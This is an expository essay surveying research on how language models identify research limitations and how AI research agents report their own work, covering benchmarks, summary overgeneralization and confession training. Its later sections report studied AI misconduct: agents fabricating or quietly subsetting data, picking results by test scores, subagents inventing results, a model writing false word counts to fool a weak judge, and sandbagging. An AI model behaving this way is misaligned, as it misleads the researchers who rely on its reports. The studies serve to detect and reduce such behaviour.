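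Matching by topic gives credit for a paraphrase, which ROUGE does not. On ACL papers, with only the authors' limitations as the reference, GPT-3.5 had a coverage of 76.6%. When the researchers gave it passages retrieved from 100 randomly chosen papers, its ROUGE score rose from 24.2 to 30.2, but its coverage fell to 40.0%. Its wording was closer to the authors', but it missed more of their points, so the two measures would lead to opposite conclusions about whether retrieval helped.

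Some of the BAGELS results are hard to interpret. The paper reports identical figures for GPT-4o mini on ACL papers in one table and on NeurIPS papers in another, so at least one label is probably wrong.

Al Azher, Guo and Alhoori (2026), in *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations*, used a similar method on 2,700 NeurIPS papers, but divided the work among several copies of a model. One copy looked for weaknesses acknowledged elsewhere in the paper, one examined the methods, and one wrote as a peer reviewer. With GPT-4o mini, coverage rose from 49.4% for a single prompt to 57.9% for the three copies, and to 64.9% with a fourth copy that drew on related papers, including later ones that cited the original. Those later papers may state the original's flaws outright, so the last figure does not show how well the system would do on a new manuscript.

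They chose coverage as their main measure because a generated limitation that matches nothing on the reference list may still be correct. This is a good reason not to treat every unmatched limitation as an error, but a model can raise its coverage simply by listing more limitations. When the researchers had Llama 3 revise its limitations in response to feedback, the share that matched the reference rose from 36.6% to 44.8%, while coverage fell from 66.5% to 53.8%. More than half of the revised limitations still matched nothing, and the score doesn't measure whether those were correct, so someone would have to check a sample of them against the papers.

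### LimitGen: finding planted flaws

One way to test whether a language model can identify a paper's limitations is to insert a flaw into the paper, so that at least one correct answer is known. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this with 500 recent papers on language processing in *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?* They used GPT-4o to make changes such as removing an important comparison or replacing a suitable dataset with an unsuitable one. People checked the results and kept 1,000 examples, covering 11 types of flaw.

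For each example, the researchers told the model which aspect of the paper to examine, such as its experimental design. The model passed if any of the top three limitations it generated identified the right type of flaw. GPT-4o then rated successful answers from 1 to 5 for how closely and specifically they addressed the planted flaw.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether related papers would help. Their system searched Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, for up to 20 candidates and had GPT-4o mini choose the five most similar. It then extracted what those papers said about methods, experiments, results and earlier work, and gave the extracts to the model under test. A model is more likely to detect that a paper lacks a standard comparison if it sees five similar papers that use one.

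The table shows the automatic scores. The paper's average detail scores count a missed flaw as zero, so the last two columns show those averages divided by the share of flaws found, which gives the average detail score of the successful answers.

| Who looked for the flaw | Found | Found with related papers | Detail when found (1–5) | Detail with related papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86.0% | – | 4.1 | – |
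| GPT-4o | 52.0% | 64.2% | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 49.1% | 53.3% | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.7% | 48.1% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 47.1% | 48.3% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| MARG, several copies of GPT-4o mini | 68.1% | 77.9% | 2.7 | 2.7 |

GPT-4o and MARG found considerably more flaws when given related papers, but the papers barely changed how specifically any system described the flaws it found. When people scored a sample of 100 examples, GPT-4o improved from 45.9% to 61.9%, so the gain does not depend on the automatic judge.

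The pass mark was low, though. The benchmark has only four types of flaw in experimental design: too few comparisons with other methods, too few datasets, unsuitable datasets, and no ablation study (a test that removes one component to see what it contributes). Without reading any of the papers, a model could list the same three types every time and be right whenever the planted flaw was one of them. Running the models on the original papers as well would show how often they report a flaw when nobody has planted one.

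In a second test, Xu and colleagues compared the models' output with reviewers' comments on 1,000 submissions to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared limitations by the number of distinct limitations across both lists. GPT-4o scored 15.9% alone and 18.8% when given related papers. Because reviewers often disagree with each other too, the overlap between two human reviewers would be a fairer standard than 100%.

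Human ratings in this test improved more than overlap did. With related papers, GPT-4o's average soundness score rose from 2.84 to 3.97 out of 5. The papers' relevance seems to matter, because GPT-4o mini gained 0.77 points from the five most similar of the 18 retrieved papers but only 0.09 from the five least similar.

### Three criticisms of the back-pain trial

The invented back-pain trial shows how a score can favour the wrong limitation. Suppose its authors admit only this:

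> Patients knew which treatment they received, which may have affected their pain scores.

The paper also reports that the people who recorded the pain scores did not know which treatment each person had received, and that the analysis excluded 20 people who had dropped out of the exercise group. A model writes three limitations. The overlap score here, a simple version of ROUGE, is the share of the 13 words in the authors' sentence that also appear in the model's.

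| Generated limitation | Quality | Shared words | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sample was small, which may have affected the results. | Generic | 4 of 13 | 31% |
| Assessors knew which treatment patients received, which may have affected their pain scores. | Specific but false | 12 of 13 | 92% |
| The analysis left out the 20 people who dropped out of the exercise group. | Specific and true | 0 of 13 | 0% |

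The false limitation scores highest, and the only one that would help a reader scores zero. A measure of meaning might not work much better. Al Azher and colleagues point out in their multi-agent study that cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of two texts, can rate "the model is effective" and "the model is ineffective" as similar. A judge that matches topics could also accept the false limitation, since both sentences are about who knew the treatments.

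A stricter judge would reject the false limitation, but only a better reference list would allow credit for the true one, because the authors never mentioned the exclusions.

### When the reference list has gaps

Comparisons with risk-of-bias assessments have shown that authors' limitations sections leave out many of the flaws that independent reviewers find. A model that reproduced these sections perfectly would leave out the same flaws. Training a model on them is worse than scoring it against them, because the model learns which weaknesses authors are willing to mention.

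Zhao, Cao and Ling (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Where Research Ideation Begins*. Their reference list of limitations, ActLim-Bench, includes a limitation if a later paper attributed it to the original work, or to a named group of methods that includes that work, and tried to fix it. Human annotators checked 400 of these records and found that 87% met all the criteria.

Their scoring also rewards specificity. Suppose later researchers worked on the problem that a model's computation grows with the square of its input length, which makes long texts impractical. A generated limitation that calls the model "computationally expensive" scores 0.2, one that identifies the component that scales poorly with length scores 0.6, and one that describes the exact problem scores 1. Each generated limitation can match only one item on the list, so repeating a point earns nothing extra.

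The researchers trained copies of the same model on 1,240 papers, varying only the source of the example limitations. They then had each copy write three limitations for newer papers and scored it by the average share of available points it earned.

| Source of the training examples | Score on limitations that later papers took up |
|---|---|
| Authors' own statements | 0.193 |
| Peer reviewers' comments | 0.219 |
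| Planted flaws | 0.236 |
| Limitations that later papers took up | 0.353 |

Training on authors' statements of limitations taught the model to predict what other authors had written, but did not help it find the limitations that later papers took up. It scored 0.47 on the first test and 0.193 on the second, where Qwen3-8B, the model the researchers started from, had scored 0.204 before this training.

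The highest score in the table is less surprising because that model was trained on the same kind of limitation it was tested on. Later papers are also an imperfect guide to which flaws are serious, because researchers take up problems they can solve and publish on, and few would build a new method around an error in someone else's data analysis. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may not pursue a limitation because of timing, resources or changing priorities.

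### How much peer reviews repair

Adding reviewers' comments makes the list longer and less dependent on what authors chose to admit. In the multi-agent study, authors supplied six or seven limitations per paper and reviewers another 10 to 12. If a reviewer of the back-pain trial had complained about the excluded patients, the specific and true limitation would have scored a point.

The BAGELS results don't show how much this helps. When GPT-4o mini read full papers, 56.8% of the limitations it wrote matched something in the reviews, but only 42.6% matched something in the combined list of authors' and reviewers' limitations. The second figure could not be lower than the first if the combined list kept every item and nothing else changed. The model that merged the lists may have lost some detail, or the comparisons may have used different papers or runs.

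In the ActLim-Bench comparison, training on reviews instead of authors' statements raised the score by only 0.026. This suggests that training on reviews fixes only a small part of the problem, at least for the weaknesses that later researchers pursue.

Reviewers also miss problems, and neither they nor a model could add the thin envelopes to the list. Some of their complaints are mistaken, and others concern problems that the authors fixed before publication. A model that repeated one of those outdated complaints would get credit for a criticism that no longer applies to the paper it read.

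Extracting the limitations can introduce further errors. In *Analysis of results in the ML research field*, Predoi (2026) tested how well Gemini 3 Flash Preview extracted stated limitations from NeurIPS papers. The model found 124 of the 137 limitations that people had marked, but it also returned 50 other statements, often because it mistook planned future work for limitations. The BAGELS annotators found no irrelevant content in a check of 1,000 papers, so the BAGELS lists may contain fewer such errors. But if such errors got into a reference list, a model would get credit for predicting planned future work.

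### The ceiling on what a reader can infer

Even with a complete reference list, a model can deduce only the weaknesses for which the text contains some evidence. Faizullah and colleagues examined 60 papers to see whether a reader could deduce the limitations that each paper's authors stated. A reader could do so in 12 papers, only partly in 35, and not at all in 13.

The ceiling is 20% of papers if "partly" counts as a failure, about 49% if it counts as half, and 78% if it counts as a success. These are shares of papers, so they don't translate exactly into shares of individual limitations, but they show that a score well below 100% may be due to missing information rather than poor reasoning.

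A model can exceed this ceiling by guessing. Most recent limitations sections at ACL and EMNLP contain a scope limitation, so a guess that a paper covers too few languages or datasets will often match. GPT-3.5's coverage of 76.6% in BAGELS is close to the most generous ceiling, though the two figures come from different papers. Some of that coverage probably came from such guesses, which a broad matching standard would accept.

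A language model that only reads a paper cannot identify flaws known only to its authors. It could say that the envelopes used to conceal treatment assignments in trials are sometimes transparent, but it could not know that the envelopes in a particular trial were. A system that ran the study and kept its logs would be better placed to report such flaws.

### Vague and repetitive criticism

In the ActLim-Bench study, the generated limitations were more often vague than false. Three researchers with experience in language processing judged 150 limitations from each system. They asked whether each was true of the paper, and whether someone who had read only that paper could turn it into a concrete next step without having to work out what it meant.

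| System | True of the paper | Concrete enough to act on | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 92% | 61% | 58% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91% | 72% | 67% |
| ActLim-8B | 89% | 88% | 80% |

ActLim-8B is the small model that Zhao and colleagues trained more fully on limitations that later papers took up. In one example, the paper being examined described a method for shortening text by deleting less important words. GPT-4 Turbo wrote that the method might not work as well on other kinds of text. ActLim-8B wrote that, when applied to computer code, the method would delete symbols and names that the remaining code needed to work. A later paper had set out to fix that problem.

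Zhao and colleagues also observed that untrained models often used all three of their allotted limitations to restate one concern, usually that the evaluation was too narrow. They penalized similar answers when training ActLim-8B and report that its lists became less repetitive.

On the main test, ActLim-8B scored 0.452, compared with 0.262 for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the best system not trained for the task. All the commercial models in this comparison date from early 2024, so the gap does not show that a small model trained for the task would beat current ones. Across versions of Qwen3 from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the share of cases in which a model picked the right limitation from eight options rose with size from 15% to 37%, but scores for writing limitations stayed between 0.18 and 0.21.

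The larger models therefore recognized a good criticism more often than they produced one, so they may be more useful for checking a list of known weaknesses than for writing one. Even the best commercial model, however, chose correctly in only 51% of cases.

### Summaries that drop the qualifications

Models can also remove limits that authors did state. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts or articles. They checked whether the summaries broadened conclusions by dropping the numbers or groups that limited a claim, changing a past result into the present tense, or turning a finding into a recommendation.

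A summary of the back-pain trial might change "exercise reduced pain in patients at two clinics" to "exercise reduces back pain" or "doctors should recommend exercise". The table shows how often summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained at least one such broad conclusion. Of the original abstracts, 20% contained one.

| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request that also asked for accuracy |
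|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for every model in the table except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, although the Claude models stayed comparatively close to the originals. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are, and the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7.

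Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models' summaries of full medical articles with experts' summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries (95% CI 3.06 to 7.70). They describe this as "nearly five times more likely", but an odds ratio exaggerates the difference in likelihood when an outcome is common. If 30% of the experts' summaries had contained a broad conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 68% of the models' summaries did, a little more than twice the experts' share.

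Their definition of overgeneralization is strict. It counts a change from "reduced" to "reduces" even if the evidence supports the broader claim, because the standard is faithfulness to the original text. The most frequent change was more serious, since it turned a claim about a stated number or share of people into one about a whole group.

The newest models in the study were those available in March 2025, so these rates should not be applied to current systems without a new test. The study measured how broad the conclusions were, not whether the summaries kept sentences from limitations sections. For someone who reads only the summary, though, losing "at two clinics" has much the same effect as losing a statement that the results may not apply elsewhere.

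## AI systems reporting on their own research

An AI research assistant that runs experiments itself can log every command, output and abandoned attempt, so it could report flaws that a reader of the finished paper would not find. Structured candor would require the assistant to turn that log into an itemized account of at least what it tried, what failed, where it departed from its instructions, what it did not verify, and how the result is most likely to be wrong.

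### One experiment, two reports

Suppose the researchers behind the invented back-pain trial want to predict which patients will drop out of an exercise programme. They give an AI assistant the records of 2,000 earlier patients and ask it to compare a new prediction method with a standard one. They tell it to set aside 400 patients for a single test at the end, and to run each method five times because the results vary by chance. The assistant returns a short paper reporting that the new method is right for 81% of the test patients and the standard method for 76%. Either of these reports could accompany the paper.

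| Item | Boilerplate report | Informative report |
|---|---|---|
| What it tried | Explored several configurations and selected the best. | Ran 14 versions of the new method and one of the standard method. The paper gives the best of the 14. The other 13 scored between 74% and 80%. |
| What failed | Some preliminary experiments did not succeed. | A version that read the physiotherapists' notes ran out of memory twice and never finished, so the notes remain untested. |
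| Departures from instructions | Made minor practical adjustments. | Scored all 14 versions on the test patients and chose the winner by that score. Ran each version once, not five times. Left out 212 patients with no pain score, 43 of them in the test group. |
| What it did not verify | The results may not generalize to other settings. | Did not check whether the 212 patients dropped out more often than the rest, or whether anyone who enrolled twice is in both the training and test groups. |
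| How the result is most likely to be wrong | Further research should confirm these findings. | The 5-point advantage is probably too large, because the winner was partly lucky. The median version scored 77%, so the real advantage may be about 1 point. |

Every statement in the boilerplate report is true, but the report could accompany almost any experiment. Someone with the log could check most of the informative report by counting the versions and seeing when the program first opened the test data. The last item requires judgment. It gives the direction and rough size of the likely error and includes a prediction that the researchers can test on new patients.

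### What two AI scientists left out

Some AI systems already run experiments and write papers about them with little or no human help. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) compared the work of two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, with the papers they wrote about it. The systems had to develop a program that could tell whether a row of coloured shapes obeyed a hidden rule. The researchers invented the task so that the systems could not have seen it in their training data.

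In one experiment, the researchers secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the answers in the test data, so a program that had learned the rule perfectly would score only about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 nevertheless reported 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97% in a fourth, without having looked at the test answers. In these runs and one other, it had used only part of the data or made up its own, and its papers sometimes failed to mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs, and neither paper disclosed it. The log for one of these runs recorded that data was invented to allow faster training or prototyping, so the information needed to complete a checklist item on departures was already available.

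Luo and colleagues also examined how the systems choose which result to pursue or report. Researchers are supposed to choose between versions of a method without using the test data. Luo and colleagues gave each system five finished candidates, then reversed the order of their test scores without changing their other scores. Before the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 never chose the candidate that was worst on the other scores. After the reversal gave that candidate the best test score, the system chose it in 49% of 200 trials. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. Readers can't tell that a system used test scores this way if its paper describes only the chosen candidate.

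The researchers then had a language model look for four kinds of flaw in the systems' projects, half of which contained the flaw in question. Given only the paper, the model was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time. The comparison slightly overstates the papers' shortcomings, because the researchers had planted some of the flaws by altering the code and logs, and the model could hardly have detected those from the paper alone.

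Even with the logs, the auditor wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects, though it caught 78% of the flaws. If one project in ten had a given flaw, checking 1,000 projects would produce about 78 correct warnings and 270 false ones, so someone would still have to look into each warning.

Evaluations of other systems have found misreporting too. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites MLR-Bench, a test in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases inspected. It also cites a 2026 study that found 114 integrity failures, mostly claims of work never done or numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), 77% of the papers by the agent Kimi Code did not match its own code or results. It also found a mismatch between plan and execution in 33% of Kimi Code's papers, 21% of Codex's and 18% of Claude Code's.

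These rates are rough. *Beyond fabrication* points out that nearly all such evidence comes from expert review or a single language model acting as judge, and that researchers have validated those judgments, if at all, only for whole submissions, not for individual claims.

### Honest papers that bury the main problem

More recent agents can report honestly and still leave readers badly informed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing time for experiments. The researchers who wrote the submissions then reviewed the agents' papers and firmly rejected both.

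The researchers read the agents' logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a better story. The agents had begun with more marketable claims and dropped them when the evidence went against them. Subagents, to which the main agent delegated tasks, invented or misrepresented results five times. The main agent had been told to double-check their work and caught all five, so none reached the final papers.

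AI reviewers, including one the agents could run themselves, raised many of the objections that the human experts made later, such as the use of hand-picked examples. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of running the better experiments they needed. One expert found the resulting paper "dense and heavily hedged, often to the point of obscuring what was actually done". The agent's own reviewer criticized "a 40-line hedged block that argues with hypothetical reviewers".

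The AI reviews also listed the most damaging flaws among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as similarly important. For papers like these, a longer limitations section would probably make this problem worse. A checklist item that requires the system to name the most likely error at least forces it to choose one, although it may choose the wrong one.

The agents ignored explicit instructions on paper length and on how long to explore before settling on an approach. Kirgis and colleagues attribute this to the agents losing track of instructions as a run went on. An agent that has lost track of an instruction is unlikely to report breaking it, so it would need to reread the original instructions when it fills in the checklist item on departures from them.

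The study covered only two research questions. The researchers repeated one of them with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software and saw many of the same failures. That agent also recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding. Both are encouraging, but a handful of runs is too few to estimate how often such agents misreport their work.

### Required disclosures at Agents4Science

Agents4Science, held online in October 2025, was the first conference with AI systems as both main authors and reviewers. It required two checklists, one adapted from NeurIPS and one on how much of the work AI had done. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organizers rejected 62 of 315 submissions as incomplete and had the rest reviewed.

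In 23.3% of submissions, the authors declared that AI had done at least 95% of the work at every stage, from hypothesis to writing. Among accepted papers, the share was 14.9%. Readers have to take these declarations on trust, because a paper doesn't show who did what.

The form also invited authors to describe the limitations of the AI models they had used. Many reported invented references, exaggerated claims and faulty code. The organizers' software searched the web for every reference in every submission and found at least one suspect reference in 142 of the 253 papers (56%), though some of those references may be real but hard to find. A general admission that a model invents references does little to help a reader judge whether a particular reference exists.

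The papers and checklists are public, so researchers could test whether authors who admitted the problem had removed more of the false references. *Science or Slop?* (2026) pairs 247 of the submissions with papers by people, and researchers could use the same pairs to compare how openly each group reports the weaknesses in its work.

### Confession training

Developers can also train a model to report its own faults. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early test of a four-step procedure for doing this, using a version of GPT-5 Thinking. The procedure uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn high scores, or rewards.

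1. The model answers a request, and the answer receives a reward for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety.
2. A further message asks for a confession. The model lists every explicit and implicit instruction that the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and describes any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls.
3. A separate reward model scores the confession on whether the list is complete, the assessment is accurate and the uncertainties are covered.
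4. Training applies that score only to the confession. Whatever the confession admits, the reward for the answer stays the same.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward scheme in which a model that earned a point by cheating on a test can keep it and earn another by admitting that it cheated. The paper compares this to a tip line where the model can turn itself in and collect a reward.

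The reward model that scores confessions can be fooled too, so the method relies on honesty being easier than deception. Suppose a false denial gets a high score half the time, while an honest admission gets one 90% of the time because the confessing model can point to exactly how it cheated. Honesty then earns more reward on average. If the fault is subtle and an honest account gets a high score only 40% of the time, denial earns more.

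OpenAI tested whether a model would confess its failures when a deliberately weak judge scored its work. The model had to write sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of a different length, and the judge increasingly accepted its answers. The same judge also scored the confessions, yet the model came to admit nearly all its failures.

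### What the error rate leaves out

OpenAI reports that, in tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This percentage is of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong, so the share of faults that went unconfessed is higher. That share would be about 22% if the model misbehaved in 20% of cases, and about 7% if it misbehaved in 60%.

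OpenAI attributes almost all of the missed confessions to ambiguous instructions or to mistakes the model had not recognized. In a follow-up, Barak and colleagues used an improved version of the training and compared confessions from before and after it. The main change in cases where the model had misbehaved was that it more often stated outright that it had failed an objective, instead of expressing uncertainty. This is useful, but it may show that the model became more thorough, not more honest. Testing whether the training cures lying would require a setting in which the model lies in its confessions before the training.

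Results appeared to get worse on a test of sandbagging (performing badly on purpose), in which the model had read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. It often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explicitly say it did so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues call these borderline cases. But in a research report, the reason for a choice can matter as much as the choice. "Used 1,788 of the 2,000 patients" is much less worrying if the other records were incomplete than if the result looked better without them.

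A blogger, abhishuoza, reproduced part of the experiment with Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. Its confessions about word counts also became more honest over 100 training steps. An exact word-counting program rewarded the confessions, so the reproduction didn't test whether a weak judge is enough. The prompt also told the model to put a count after each sentence, so the model didn't discover the trick of writing false word counts on its own.

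The blogger then tried instructions that pressured the model to look compliant. It stayed honest when told that failed answers would count against its score. But when instructed always to claim full compliance, it confessed to only about 3% of its failures. A company that wanted clean reports from its research assistant might get them by including such an instruction.

### Candor that varies between training runs

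Many models learn to solve problems from rewards that ignore whether they admit failure. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of such rewards using an arithmetic puzzle in which a model must combine four numbers to reach a target. They took a small model that often admitted failure and rewarded it only for correct solutions, repeating this training 20 times.

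The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. They falsely claimed success in 9% to 28% of failures. The average admission rate was 63%, close to the starting model's 68%, so someone who looked only at the average would have missed how rarely some models admitted failure.

Tiny differences in training were enough to change how often a model admitted its failures. In the most extreme of eight tests, the researchers took one half-trained model and continued its training ten times, changing only the random choices in its later attempts. The final models admitted between 11% and 88% of their failures. The main results come from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Admissions also varied widely in a model with 32 billion parameters, although its success on the puzzles varied more too.

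Discouraging the model from drifting away from its original behaviour on failed attempts made admissions more consistent, but it also made the small models solve fewer puzzles. Feng and colleagues also found that a clear rule can stabilize a behaviour. Without a rule for when to begin with "Thanks for the question", models ended up doing so anywhere from 0% to 90% of the time. With an explicit cue for when to use the phrase, 19 of 20 models followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. A fixed requirement to report failures might therefore work better than a general hope for candor, although a stock phrase is easier to standardize than an admission because it doesn't have to be true.

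### General statements about honesty

Asking a model how it usually behaves is a poor substitute for a report on a particular run. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' descriptions of themselves with their behaviour. When the models received only an abstract description of a situation, the correlation between what they said they would do and what they did was only 0.04. They also understated their harmful behaviour. Their answers about AI assistants in general predicted their own behaviour slightly better, with a correlation of 0.16. The little they could report about themselves was therefore probably mostly true of any assistant, and so close to boilerplate.

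Developers describe their models' honesty in system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and risks. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a review of one such document, reports that honesty improved quite a bit over earlier models. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic writes that the model often says it cannot introspect reliably. This warning is sensible, but it applies equally to every answer the model gives. System cards are also self-reports by the developer. Even if a model is more honest in general, it may still not mention 13 discarded versions of an experiment.

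### Different incentives for authors and models

A conference can promise human authors that reviewers will not punish candor, but it cannot control how reviewers react. An AI developer can keep that promise during training, because it decides which rewards affect which outputs. This is the best reason to expect more candor from AI systems than from people.

Even if training never lowers a model's reward for admitting a fault, that protection ends when training does. Customers may prefer an assistant whose reports admit fewer faults, and a developer that wants to sell to them may choose the version of a model that admits fewer. The model would then be under much the same pressure as an author who fears rejection.

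Research by AI systems should also be easier to check, because software can log an agent's every action. Readers of a medical trial rarely see such a day-to-day record, but readers of AI research will see one only if someone keeps and releases the log. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI-scientist systems, found that 83% released code but only 38% released the execution records and random seeds needed to retrace a run. *Beyond the Text* (2026) examined 188 code repositories produced by research agents and found that 92 could not be reliably checked, 79 of them because a dataset or trained model was unavailable.

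If the records exist, software can compare every reported number with them. This check would probably cost much less than an expert check like the one at *BMJ Open*. Agents can also rerun code, as Dong and colleagues did for a conference.

Reporting formats are much easier to test on AI systems than on human authors. Most authors in the GRReaT trial of writing templates never sent in a manuscript. With an AI system, researchers could copy a finished run and ask each copy to report on it in a different format. The reports would all describe the same events, so a consistent difference over many runs would be due to the format. The expensive experiments would need to run only once. The findings might not hold for the next version of the model, because candor varied so much between training runs, but the test would be inexpensive to repeat.

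Candor is also harder to obtain from a model because it can produce 40 lines of careful-sounding hedges almost instantly, while even a vague limitations paragraph takes a researcher some time. The reader then has to find the one sentence that matters.

Training can also reward those hedges. Confessions are meant to work because telling the truth is the easiest way to earn the reward, but the easiest truth is often a generic one. "The sample may be too small" is simple to write, hard to dispute and nearly always correct. OpenAI's format partly prevents this by requiring a verdict on every instruction. In the dropout study, the model would have had to report whether it followed the instruction to set the test patients aside until the end. If the researchers had not given that instruction, a confession could be accurate on every listed point and never mention the problem.

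A checker that is the same model as the author, or a similar one, may overlook the same faults. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own reviewer mostly rated the papers "Weak Reject", while the experts gave them "Reject" and "Strong Reject". Both papers were bad, so the researchers could not tell whether the AI reviewer recognized poor work or would have rejected anything. Shared blind spots probably matter most for judgments like these. Checking a reported number against a results file takes much less judgment, and the main agent did catch the five misreported results.

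### Flaws that the model has not noticed

A model cannot report a flaw it has not noticed, and OpenAI found that most missed confessions in its experiments were due to confusion. But a good reporting form can lead a model to notice more flaws. When abhishuoza told untrained models to number every word before confessing, most of their incorrect confessions disappeared. The models had been able to count the words but often hadn't done so.

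A form can also require facts whose importance the model does not recognize. An assistant may see nothing wrong with choosing the best of 14 versions by their test scores, but if it has to state how many versions it ran and how it chose between them, a statistician will see the problem. Similarly, under CONSORT's item on allocation concealment, a researcher can describe the envelopes used to conceal treatment assignments without understanding how they might bias the trial. An assistant can also list the checks it did not run without knowing what they would have shown.

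Models can sometimes report more about themselves than their training examples directly show. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) studied models that had learned broad bad habits from narrow training data. Some of their self-reports described the general habit, such as giving false information, rather than just repeating an example, such as the claim that the moon is made of cheese. However, recognizing a habit is different from finding an error in a particular experiment.

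Pointing out a flaw to an AI system does not always lead it to report the flaw clearly. In one test by Feng and colleagues, telling the model that its attempt had failed made its admissions no more consistent than inserting a paragraph break did. Supplying the first few words of a report had a larger effect. Kirgis and colleagues found that agents repeatedly told about their main flaws still buried them among minor ones.

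No form will catch every flaw. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model might answer every question honestly in its confession and still leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about. They suggest that its written reasoning may reveal more of these problems, because it does not follow a fixed format. But the reasoning would not help if a clinic had recorded some of the 2,000 patients as dropouts when they had only moved to another branch, because the assistant's log would show that it had used the records exactly as it received them.
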